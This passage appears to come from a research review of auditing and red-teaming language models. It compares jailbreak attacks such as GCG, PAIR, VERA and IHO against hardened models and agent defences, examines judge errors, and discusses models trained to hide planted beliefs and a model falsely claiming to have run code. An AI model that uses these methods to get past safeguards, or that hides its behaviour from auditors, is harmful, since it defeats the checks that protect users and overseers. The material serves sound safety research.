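The three tools that read activations were also limited to the same 50 generic prompts in every run, and the agent couldn't point them at a conversation it found suspicious. The prompt generators could accept a hint from the agent and run up to 100 new prompts at a time. The comparison is therefore partly between fixed and adaptive tools, and an activation reader that the agent could direct might do better.

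Planted behaviours may be unusually easy for white-box tools to find, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A failure that emerges over the whole of training may not leave such a concentrated trace.

A model may barely have the behaviour planted in it, and an auditor who misses that behaviour would still count as having failed. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours well above the ordinary model's rate. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a preregistered check to some of these and used only the seven that showed the behaviour clearly.

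### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the auditor has the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, the trace left by fine-tuning can itself be a clue. *Diff Mining* runs both versions of the model on the same ordinary web text, without generating responses, and subtracts the earlier version's logits from the fine-tuned version's, as logit-difference amplification does. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. With 1,000 passages and 30 positions in each, there are 30,000 lists.

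These differences, like the log-probability of a chosen response, can reveal changes far too small to appear in samples. For example, fine-tuning could make "chocolate" 100 times more likely in an article about football, enough to put the word on the list, but the model might still almost never write it there.

*Diff Mining* compares this logit method with an earlier white-box method that uses differences in activations. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data makes the trace fainter. The logit method surfaced more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture tested, from no unrelated text to twice as much unrelated text as planted material. An agent based on GPT-5 also described the fine-tuning better when it had those tokens than when it had the activation method's output or could only question the two models. With these two methods, grey-box access to two models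 was more useful than white-box access.

The hardest test used an open copy of the model from Anthropic's game. Its developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score responses during training, and then trained it to hide those beliefs. A single pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. One token was "chocolate", which matched the belief that recipes score higher if they include chocolate.

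A related token is only a lead, though. An auditor who saw "JavaScript" on the list would not learn that the planted belief concerns semicolons. The results also depend on the text used. For a planted belief about colour words in Spanish replies, tokens for colours appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text. In another model, the method also picked up the format of the training data, and one cluster of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic training documents.

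Other comparisons start from the responses. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences between models, using replies from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simple baseline, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs, and the method groups similar descriptions into hypotheses. The other method looks for differences in sparse autoencoder features. On new prompts, the two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate and interesting. The baseline's hypotheses were more general, such as that one model gives harmful advice, while the feature method's often concerned particular words or punctuation.

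This is weaker evidence against internal access than it may seem, because the features came from a separate model that read the finished replies. Both methods were therefore black-box with respect to the targets. Both found the planted behaviour in a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. Neither found it in a model trained to assume that the user is a woman, because the assumption never appeared in the replies. Both methods instead reported shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning but not the planted behaviour. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption.

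*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a method that learns a shared set of features from the activations of two models and reserves some features for each model alone. On synthetic data with known answers, reserving features recovered more of the concepts unique to one model but also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider the additional concepts worth the false positives in safety audits. However, agents in AuditBench wasted effort on false leads, which suggests that false positives could hinder audits more than it seems.

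### Behaviours that nobody planted

Two Anthropic projects give very different impressions of how useful it is to read activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In a task based on Anthropic's original game, agents that could read these descriptions found the root cause of the planted misalignment more often than agents with other tools. They could succeed without the training data, which had been important to the 2025 agent. The descriptions sometimes include false details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

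*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) then tested such tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An agent saw a transcript containing an odd behaviour, such as a coding mistake, and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. The researchers knew the answer because they had made the edit and sampled 30 new replies. Some agents could also use a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, all of which had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. None of the three improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, both of which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

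Karvonen's test differs from the planted games in its task as well as in its use of natural behaviours. In the planted games, the agent has to discover a behaviour it hasn't seen, and a hint about the topic can be decisive, whereas in Karvonen's test the agent already knows the behaviour and has to work out its cause. The tools could still help discover behaviours in ordinary models, but success on planted behaviours is not enough to establish that.

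Kane and colleagues have evidence of a white-box method working on both kinds. They fine-tune the target on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but update only a small share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should learn to show it openly with less training. They measure

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction of the parameters / score after training all of them

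and compare the result with that of a control model or a control behaviour. On the seven Qwen3-14B models from AuditBench, the method separated each model from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when it updated 10% to 20% of the parameters. The examples only had to be on a related topic. For the model that criticises AI regulation, they dismissed a company's internal safety checks.

The natural case came from *WeirdChat*, whose search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters updated, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviours. The auditor doesn't need to know which prompts trigger a behaviour, but has to suspect the behaviour before writing the examples. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the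 method with other tools in a realistic audit.

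## Contests between attack methods on the same models

Researchers run contests between several attacks on the same models to find out whether guided searches beat black-box ones. The winner often depends on how the organisers measure effort and success.

### What a fair contest holds fixed

Every attack should face the same target, with the same system prompt, chat format and numerical precision, and should try to elicit the same behaviours. One judge should score all the replies at one threshold. The attacks also need equal budgets, but there are several ways to measure a budget. Suppose three attacks need the following effort to get their first success, with compute measured in multiples of the cost of scoring one short prompt:

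| Attack | Steps | Queries per step | Total queries | Compute per query | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Random variations of the request | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 5 | 15,000 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 60 | 10 | 600 | 50 | 30,000 |

Only the token search succeeds within 50 steps, only the language model succeeds within 1,000 queries, and only the random variations succeed within 16,000 units of compute.

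The amount of work in one iteration depends on how the attack was designed, so giving attacks equal iterations doesn't necessarily give them equal numbers of queries. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) gives every method 300 iterations and describes this as fair, although one iteration of standard GCG scores 512 prompts. PAIR, a black-box attack in which a language model rewrites its prompt after reading the target's reply, usually runs many conversations in parallel for a few iterations. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports that PAIR jailbroke GPT-4.1 in fewer iterations than an attack that only edits a suffix. This doesn't show that PAIR needed fewer queries, because it made many more calls in each iteration.

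*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for running these contests, records queries, elapsed time and arithmetic operations separately. It also separates the compute used to find a prompt from the compute used to sample replies to it. Most of GCG's compute goes to finding the prompt, while most of Best-of-N's goes to sampling replies.

Bugs can affect a comparison of attacks as much as differences in budget. When the toolbox's developers corrected errors in how existing code handled tokens, GCG's success rate rose by up to 28% on some models, with the same algorithm, weights and test set. In a comparison that used the uncorrected code, the effect of these errors would have looked like a weakness of the algorithm.

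The number of attempts matters because judges make mistakes. If an attack succeeds when any of n replies passes the judge, and the judge wrongly passes a share e of harmless replies, the apparent success rate on a model that never fails is

1 - (1 - e)^n

if the errors are independent. With 512 attempts, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 produces a success rate of 40%, and an error rate of 1 in 100 produces one above 99%. Giving every attack 512 attempts doesn't fully solve this, since some attacks draw out more of the odd replies that judges get wrong.

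### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the defences add protective text to the prompt, some train the target on earlier attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some set a hidden test that an attack should fail. Eight of the 12 protect agents, which are models that use software tools and can encounter malicious instructions in the data they read.

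| Attack | What guided it | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (GCG) | Gradients and loss | RPO | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | Log-probabilities, sometimes with a judge's score | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | 98% on RPO, 100% on circuit breakers, and success in every case tested on the other two |
| Search by a language model | Replies and a critic model's score, plus the confidence of any filter | The eight for agents | At best 71% on PIGuard and 90% or more on each of the others |
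| People | The agent's visible reasoning and actions | Defences for agents | At least one success in each of the 29 scenarios shared with the search |

These results don't rank the attacks, because the researchers picked the attack they expected to work best against each defence, and they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. The gradient attack was tested only against RPO, a defence that adds a protective passage to the prompt. It came within two points of reinforcement learning there, but both attacks used the target's probabilities. The reward for reinforcement learning combined a classifier's score with the perplexity of a harmful reply, which falls as the reply's log-probability rises. The RPO results therefore show that an attacker could do without gradients, but not that the target's text output alone would have been enough.

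The search attack came closest to a text-only method. Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts, the target's replies and a critic's score from 1 to 10, then wrote new prompts. Nasr's team call log-probability "not useful" for scoring this attack, although it guided their reinforcement learning. The tasks may explain the difference. StruQ's test requires one fixed phrase, so it is obvious which log-probability to measure, whereas an attack on an agent succeeds when the agent takes certain actions, which it can do with many different wordings.

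The search did less well on GPT-5 Mini. It succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one, so the target model mattered more than most of the defences. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed.

The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 shared scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one run of a program with a crowd, since a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two. People broke the scenarios that the search missed, and they did so without seeing any logits or gradients. Finding those failures therefore did not require internal access, though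 lacking it may have slowed people down.

### Trained black-box attackers against GCG

Two projects train a language model to write attacks using only the target's replies, then compare it with GCG. In the first, Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERA*, trained a separate attacker for each harmful behaviour. The attacker learns to maximise

average of [log p(harmful reply | prompt) + log prior(prompt) - log attacker(prompt)]

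The second term keeps the prompts fluent and the third keeps them varied, much as in the objective for investigator models. Computing the first term would require the target's probabilities and a list of every harmful reply, so VERA uses a judge's score in place of the probability.

These are the success rates on HarmBench for the six open models:

| Target | GCG | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.5% | 10.8% |
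| Llama-2-13B | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| Orca2-7B | 46.0% | 72.0% |
| R2D2 | 5.5% | 63.5% |

VERA's attack success rate averages about 50% and GCG's about 40%, but these averages include R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG. Without R2D2, the averages are nearly equal, at 47.7% for VERA and 47.1% for GCG. The two attacks also didn't have matched budgets, because the GCG figures come from HarmBench's public leaderboard.

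Training improved VERA's attacker. Success fell from 94.0% to 48.5% when the researchers froze the attacker, had it write the same number of prompts and kept the best one. The choice of judge during training also mattered. VERA used one HarmBench classifier for the training reward and another to score the final results, while attackers trained on other judges' scores reached 89% and 83%. Lochab and colleagues attribute the difference to better calibration, but the similarity between the two HarmBench classifiers could also explain it.

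The budget also decided the winner when researchers compared VERA, on Vicuna-7B, with two black-box methods that mutate human-written jailbreak templates. With 100 prompts per behaviour, the template methods did slightly better. With 1,250 seconds per behaviour, VERA found at least 2.5 times as many successful prompts, because it writes them in large parallel batches. It also sent the target more queries, which would cost an auditor more on a paid commercial model.

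The second project is Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), from *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026). IHO starts from the approach that needed no information from the target, a diffusion model that fills in prompts. In each of six cycles, the attacker writes prompts, the target replies, and a judge called StrongREJECT scores the replies from 0 to 1. Direct preference optimisation then trains the attacker on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring prompts.

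The table gives success rates on 40 behaviours that IHO did not train on. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker that other researchers trained by reinforcement learning.

| Target | GCG | Jailbreak-R1 | Untrained diffusion | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| Hardened with circuit breakers | 0% | 17% | 25% | 72% |
| Hardened with LAT | 10% | 38% | 23% | 45% |
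| Hardened with CAT | 0% | 45% | 23% | 53% |

Each attack got 512 replies per behaviour and succeeded if at least one scored above 0.8. This limit equalised the sampling but not the preparation. Before sampling began, IHO had used about 92,000 replies from each target to train on 60 other behaviours, and GCG had run 500 optimisation steps on each behaviour tested.

GCG's replies also came from roughly the last ten steps of its search, with 50 replies per step, so they tested only a few very similar suffixes, whereas the diffusion attacker can spread its 512 attempts over many different prompts. Choosing varied suffixes from the whole run, as RAILS does, might narrow the gap on the ordinary models, but it seems unlikely to raise GCG from 0% to 72%.

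The same paper also ranks the methods by efficiency, but its operation counts leave out the work done beforehand. GCG ranks first, needing under 10^14 operations to reach a 30% success rate, compared with about 2 × 10^14 for IHO. The work omitted for GCG, scoring 256,000 prompts of about 100 tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model, takes roughly 4 × 10^17 operations, thousands of times more than the paper counts.

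IHO's developers checked whether the attacker had only learned to exploit its judge. On the model with circuit breakers, training raised the attacker's score from 25% to 72% under StrongREJECT, but only from 50% to 60% under HarmBench's classifier. On Llama-3-8B, the HarmBench score stayed at 88%. The gains on the LAT and CAT models held up much better under HarmBench, at 20 and 25 points. Some of IHO's advantage therefore depends on the judge, especially on the target where its lead over GCG looked largest.

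One of the developers also labelled replies by hand without knowing which attack had produced them. For the untrained diffusion attack on the circuit-breaker model, StrongREJECT gave a success rate of 36.7% and the human labels gave 11.7%. IHO still led both Jailbreak-R1 and the untrained attack after a correction based on these labels, but the check didn't include GCG.

IHO can also attack systems that GCG can't. GLM-5.3-Flash is a commercial model that users reach through an interface with its own content filter, so outsiders don't have access to its gradients. Before the human correction, an IHO attacker trained on this model succeeded on 85.0% of behaviours with 128 attempts at each, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1.

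### Access or optimiser?

GCG's defeats may mean that internal signals add little once a strong language model writes the tests, or that token-level gradient methods make poor use of good signals. The contests with IHO and VERA don't show which explanation is right, because the methods differ in access, objective and kind of prompt all at once.

A better test of the first reading is to keep the attack the same and change what the attacker can see. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) did this on seven models in *Bits Leaked per Query*. When the attacker saw only the replies, attacks needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Adding logits cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. An attack that paraphrased the request without using any feedback gained nothing from the logits.

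This is good evidence that logits can save queries, with some reservations. The adaptive attacks were PAIR and GCG, and standard GCG needs gradients, which none of the disclosure settings includes. For harmful requests, the judge was a moderation service that flags any harmful content, so a flagged reply might not answer the request. The largest saving came from the written reasoning, which is text and doesn't require access to logits.

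Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem about the minimum number of queries:

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the tolerated error and I is the number of bits each query reveals about the property the attacker wants to know. The theorem is false as stated. If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely and one reply settles it, then I is 1 bit and one query leaves no error, but the formula requires about ten queries for an error of 1 in 1,000. The measured query counts don't depend on the theorem.

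Results from investigator models also count against the first reading, though less consistently. Li and colleagues' investigator did better with log-probabilities than with a verifier's score alone, but PRBO beat direct training only in some settings.

The second reading is easier to support, because several comparisons hold the signal fixed and vary how the search uses it. GCG far outperformed AutoPrompt with the same gradients and number of measurements, and RAILS roughly matched GCG without any gradients. Such large differences between similar algorithms suggest that GCG also leaves much of the available information unused.

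*Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) gives a signal like GCG's to a language model. An attacker model writes several prompts, and the method uses the target's log-probabilities to rank them by how likely each makes a compliant opening. A second model explains why the better prompts might be better, and a third uses the explanation to revise the attacker's instructions. The search keeps the most promising instructions and returns to earlier ones when a revision doesn't help.

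This method outperformed token searches on many targets, particularly those trained to resist attacks, although it used no gradients. That favours the second reading. It also outperformed PAIR and another text-only attack, and the improvement was large when the attacker was a weak model. The comparison with PAIR does not isolate the value of log-probabilities, because PAIR also lacks the explanations and the search over instructions. A fairer control would run the whole procedure with a judge's scores in place of the log-probabilities.

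VERA's worst results fit the pattern seen with investigator models, where internal signals helped most when the target almost always refused. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses most harmful requests, GCG's success rate was three times VERA's, and Lochab and colleagues acknowledge that uniformly low scores from the judge slow VERA's training. IHO had an easier start on many targets because the untrained diffusion model already produced some successful attacks to learn from.

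## Tests of whether a failure is genuine or an artefact

A search that sends thousands of prompts to a target and keeps the highest-scoring replies will collect scoring errors as well as real failures. In the contests between attacks, most of IHO's gain on one hardened target disappeared when a different judge scored the replies. An auditor therefore has to check whether the reply is really bad, and then whether anyone would or could send the prompt.

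### Four cases

Suppose developers train a cooking assistant never to claim that it has a life history, and an auditor searches for prompts that make it do so. The search might return any of the following:

| What the search found | Example | Is it a genuine failure? |
|---|---|---|
| The reply meets the surrogate objective but is harmless | The search makes the opening "When I was a child" very likely. The assistant writes it, then explains that it never had a childhood. | No |
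| The reply fools the judge | The user asked for a story told by a grandmother, and the judge takes her memories for the assistant's. | No |
| The reply is bad, but no ordinary user would send the prompt | A string of word fragments makes the assistant reminisce about its school days. | Yes, but it matters little for accidents |
| The prompt is odd, but an adversary could send it | Someone copies the same string from a website and pastes it in. | Yes, and it matters for attacks |

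The string of word fragments appears twice because its importance depends on the purpose of the audit. It hardly matters if the auditor wants to know what will happen to ordinary users, since none of them will type it, but it does matter if the auditor is worried about attackers, because one person can find the string and share it.

### Harmless replies that count as successes

A token search can lower its loss without producing a failure, so researchers need some way of checking the replies. Many have used prefix matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on two very small models and scored the replies both by prefix matching and with GPT-4o, which judged whether the content was harmful. They used AdvBench, a standard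 set of harmful requests, and a set of coding requests. These were the success rates:

| Target and test set | Prefix matching | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |

Prefix matching can also make a new method look better than it is. Tan's team tested a version of GCG that chooses token swaps partly at random. On Llama, it raised the AdvBench success rate to 73.6% as measured by prefix matching, but the rate as judged by GPT-4o hardly changed. Prefix matching was useless on gpt-oss-20b, a larger model, because that model rarely writes stock refusals in its visible reasoning. GPT-4o judged 4.0% of the model's AdvBench replies harmful. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, so its figures are only a stricter estimate.

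Judges that score the whole reply can make stranger mistakes. In an example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the prompt asked a Llama 2 chat model how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. The model replied that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient, and a classifier gave this reply a 0.987 probability of being toxic. The reply is wrong about cats, but few people would call it toxic. The paper also reports that human volunteers never got a reply that scored above 0.5, and treats this as evidence that automated red-teaming is strong. But the volunteers may have got lower scores because they were trying to elicit toxic replies, whereas the search was optimised for the classifier's score.

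A judge can also credit an attack for causing the wrong failure. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against the safeguards on a financial-services system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each attack had achieved its stated objective. The researchers selected 274 credited successes in which the judge's explanation suggested a different problem from the one the attack was meant to cause. One researcher read all 274 and found that none had achieved its objective. This doesn't show how often the judge was wrong overall, because the researchers chose only cases that looked suspicious.

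A second model, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274. It also rejected about a third of the successes Opus had credited in a wider sample, and nobody has established how many of those rejections were correct. The bank's researchers trained a third model, Laya, on Opus's verdicts until it agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time. Laya is therefore a cheap substitute for Opus, but it may have learned Opus's mistakes as well, and high agreement doesn't rule that out.

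The input can be at fault even when the scoring works as designed. In another of the bank's tasks, the attacker had to hide a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, so that a detector would miss it. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes its last digit, its success isn't genuine, because the text doesn't contain the given information. When the information was missing, one older automated check wrongly reported it as present 13.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Jev.

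### Do odd inputs show what a model has learned?

Even when a bizarre prompt draws a plainly bad reply, a sceptic may say that it reveals nothing about the model's normal behaviour. The best-known argument to the contrary comes from image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered pictures in ways that people would not notice but that made a classifier choose the wrong class, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then labelled each altered picture with that wrong class and trained a new classifier only on these pictures.

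All or nearly all of the labels in this training set would look wrong to a person. Yet the new classifier did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats and help to identify them. A classifier uses these patterns because they work, even though people don't notice them. On this view, a search that finds an odd input has found something the model relies on all the time.

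Preetum Nakkiran replied in the same year with a counterexample. He altered pictures in ways that fooled one classifier but not others, and training on those pictures taught a new classifier nothing useful about real ones. So some odd inputs expose a useful pattern in the data, while others expose a quirk of one model's weights. Testing an input on other models helps distinguish the two, which can't be done by looking at the input alone.

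The argument is also harder to apply to prompts. Ilyas and colleagues changed their pictures so little that the correct answer stayed the same and each picture remained close to an ordinary one. A suffix made of word fragments can be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may be weak evidence of how it handles normal text. The word "nobody", which made a classifier wrongly predict contradictions, is closer to the image case because Wallace's team could trace its effect to word counts in the training data, an explanation that most suffixes from token searches lack.

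Finally, a real pattern may almost never affect users. The features argument concerns what the model has learned, so an auditor worried about accidents also needs to know how often the pattern appears in ordinary prompts. An auditor worried about attacks doesn't need the argument, because a quirk of one set of weights is just as useful to an attacker as a real pattern, at least until the developers change the weights.

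### Neuron coverage and invalid images

People who test image classifiers ran into these problems before language models were widely used. Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage partly because it varies between test sets. The 10,000 standard test images activated between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three classifiers for digits. This variation makes neuron coverage more informative than code coverage, but it doesn't show that searching for higher coverage finds more genuine failures.

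*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) added a term to existing attack algorithms that pushed the search towards higher neuron coverage, then examined the resulting tests. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, inputs that were less natural, and classifier predictions that were more skewed towards particular classes.

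*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier coverage-guided tools found failures because part of their search was adversarial, rather than because it raised coverage. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide up, so a search looking for them would succeed whether or not it also raised coverage. The comparison of token searches with and without the gradient follows the same reasoning.

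Newer measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) examines a well-regarded coverage measure from 2023 and finds that it breaks two basic rules: adding tests should never lower coverage, and running the same tests in a different order should not change it.

A generated image may not be a fair test. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) studied five image generators on three classification tasks, with 220 human assessors. Automated validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time, so automated checks reduce the need for human review but can't replace it. Some of the accepted images also no longer matched their expected labels. If a generator turns an 8 into a clear 3, the image is valid and the classifier is right to call it a 3, but the test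 records a failure. The same can happen with text when a search rewrites a harmful request until it asks for something harmless.

Two 2026 projects try to keep the images valid during the search. Merabishvili and colleagues do it by pulling each image's internal code, w, towards the generator's average code:

new code = average + ψ × (w - average)

Setting ψ to 1 removes the constraint, and smaller values give more typical images. For handwritten digits, people accepted the most images at ψ = 0.6 (20 of 25), and accepted only 17 when the constraint was tightened to 0.5. Typical images are also more alike, and the variety score fell from 0.194 with no constraint to 0.152 at ψ = 0.6. Pictures of clothing had little room to improve, since people accepted 23 of 25 with no constraint. For small colour photographs, the number accepted rose only from 13 to 17. An auditor would have to tune the constraint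 for each kind of image. The acceptance figures rest on the opinions of two assessors.

Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, use gradients to search among the images that a diffusion model can produce. They leave the diffusion model unchanged and attach a small network to it, which they adjust for each test until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer. The loss rewards that answer and penalises changes to the original image, but neither term measures whether the picture still shows the same object. They therefore asked people whether the label was still correct, how realistic the image looked, and whether they were unsure.

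They report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than two earlier generators, and human ratings of realism up to 90% higher. Using gradients therefore doesn't have to produce unnatural inputs. The outcome depends largely on what the search is allowed to change, and a search restricted to realistic images is less likely to end up with noise.

### An old trait or a new route to it?

A gradient search can also raise the opposite worry, that the developers have hidden a failure without removing it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) studies a way to train on harmful examples without making the model harmful. In ordinary inoculation prompting, a system prompt such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice" accompanies every harmful example. The model learns to link the behaviour to the prompt and shows it much less when the prompt is absent. Because any user can type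 that prompt, Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new token that cannot be typed, and deleted the token before deployment.

The researchers tried this on versions of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo with 27 to 32 billion parameters, using reckless advice about sports and finance. On 21 hand-written prompts outside role-play, the models' average danger score was at most 0.02 higher than the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

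The researchers then used GCG, with access to the model's weights, to fill in a 20-token system prompt. The loss rewarded prompts that made the opening of a reckless answer more likely than a safe version of it. The search kept only prompts that a user could type. For each model and topic, the researchers ran one search each against the original model, a version inoculated with an English label, and the version inoculated with the hidden token.

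The table gives the share of answers that were both dangerous and believable, using whichever of the three prompts worked best on each model:

| Model and topic | Original | English label | Hidden token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, sports | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemma, finance | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| OLMo, sports | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| OLMo, finance | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen, sports | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
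| Qwen, finance | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |

The reckless advice reappeared on Gemma and OLMo. The original models had low rates of such advice on the same prompts, which shows that most of the behaviour came from the training on harmful examples rather than from the prompts.

However, the prompts took a different route from the hidden token, as all 18 asked for wrong or misleading advice among their unreadable fragments. Africa and Holmes also compared the activations from these prompts with those from the hidden token. None of the prompts came closer to the hidden token than ordinary typed prompts did. On Gemma, the sports prompt found against the hidden-token model moved the activations 84% of the way along the token's direction, while typing "Give a lie answer" moved them 89%. The search had found the old trait through a garbled request for bad advice and had not recovered the hidden trigger.

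A person could have found part of this without gradients. One hand-written prompt, about an adrenaline coach who thinks safety rules ruin extreme sports, raised Gemma's rate of believable dangerous advice to 37 percentage points above the original model's, on the stricter measure used in the table. The trait's return is a genuine failure for an audit of attacks, although an input filter could probably catch the garbled prompts. Those prompts matter much less than the coach prompt if the audit is about accidents.

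The result for Qwen is weaker evidence than it looks. Putting the deleted token back makes the trait return, so the training hid the trait rather than erasing it. The search tested 16,000 candidate prompts (64 swaps in each of 250 steps), a sixteenth as many as a standard GCG run. A longer search, or one with a different objective, might have found a prompt that restored the trait on Qwen as well.

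The choice of score also mattered. On OLMo, the original model's average danger score under the best sports prompt was 0.94, almost as high as the hidden-token model's 0.98. Most of the original model's dangerous answers were not believable, and the stricter measure excludes them. Without that measure, the search would seem to have found recklessness in a model that nobody had trained to be reckless. Africa and Holmes designed the measure after seeing the search results, so hindsight may have influenced it. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the believability ratings on 85% of 240 answers. It rated the original models' answers as believable more often than the main judge did, and the hidden-token models' answers less often, so the true gap may be smaller than the one in the table.

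### Searching for kinds of question

The most direct way to deal with unnatural inputs is to search for categories of question instead of individual prompts. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a black-box method, searching for categories such as questions in Chinese about family roles. If many different questions in a category lead to bad replies, the failure can't depend on one peculiar wording.

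To get realistic categories, Rahn's team collected 1.4 million public user queries and had a language model describe each with ten attributes covering its topic, tone, style and format. They trained one small model to write categories made of such attributes and another to write questions that fit a given category. They also trained a reward model for each of 12 principles, such as not being sexist, not encouraging illegal behaviour and not claiming a life history. A category's score is the average over the target's replies to 16 questions.

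The researchers tried two ways of searching. One uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to produce higher-scoring categories. The other keeps the five highest-scoring questions and replies found so far and asks a language model what the questions have in common. This second search then tries new questions with some or all of those attributes, along with questions from random categories. Neither search changes the model that writes the questions, which keeps the questions natural.

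The baseline draws categories at random and keeps the best one, which Rahn and colleagues compare to simulating a deployment. Each method could send the target up to 102,400 questions. Reinforcement learning and the iterative search both beat the baseline in every test, across all 12 principles on Llama-3.1-8B and three principles on each of four models. For illegal behaviour on GPT-4.1-Mini, the best random category scored -1.63, the iterative search reached 2.13 and reinforcement learning reached 2.40. The reward models learned from comparisons between pairs of replies, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A gap of 4 means that the reward model assigns a probability of about 98% to the higher-scoring reply being the worse one, but the gap can't be converted into a failure rate.

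This comparison has two weaknesses. The reward model that guided each search also scored the result, so part of the advantage could come from exploiting its mistakes. The comparison also left out the filter that removes questions openly asking for bad behaviour, so the searches often found something close to a jailbreak. One of the winning categories, for example, got GPT-4.1-Mini to swear at the user in Spanish. The comparison therefore shows that the searches are efficient, but not how efficiently they find innocent questions with bad answers.

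With the filter on, Rahn's team found surprising categories across seven models released in 2024 or 2025. When asked for prison survival items, GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended contraband. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology, Llama-3.1-8B predicted that AI would rule over humanity. It was far more likely to make this prediction in Chinese and in list form. An auditor reading one prompt at a time might not have noticed that the language and format mattered.

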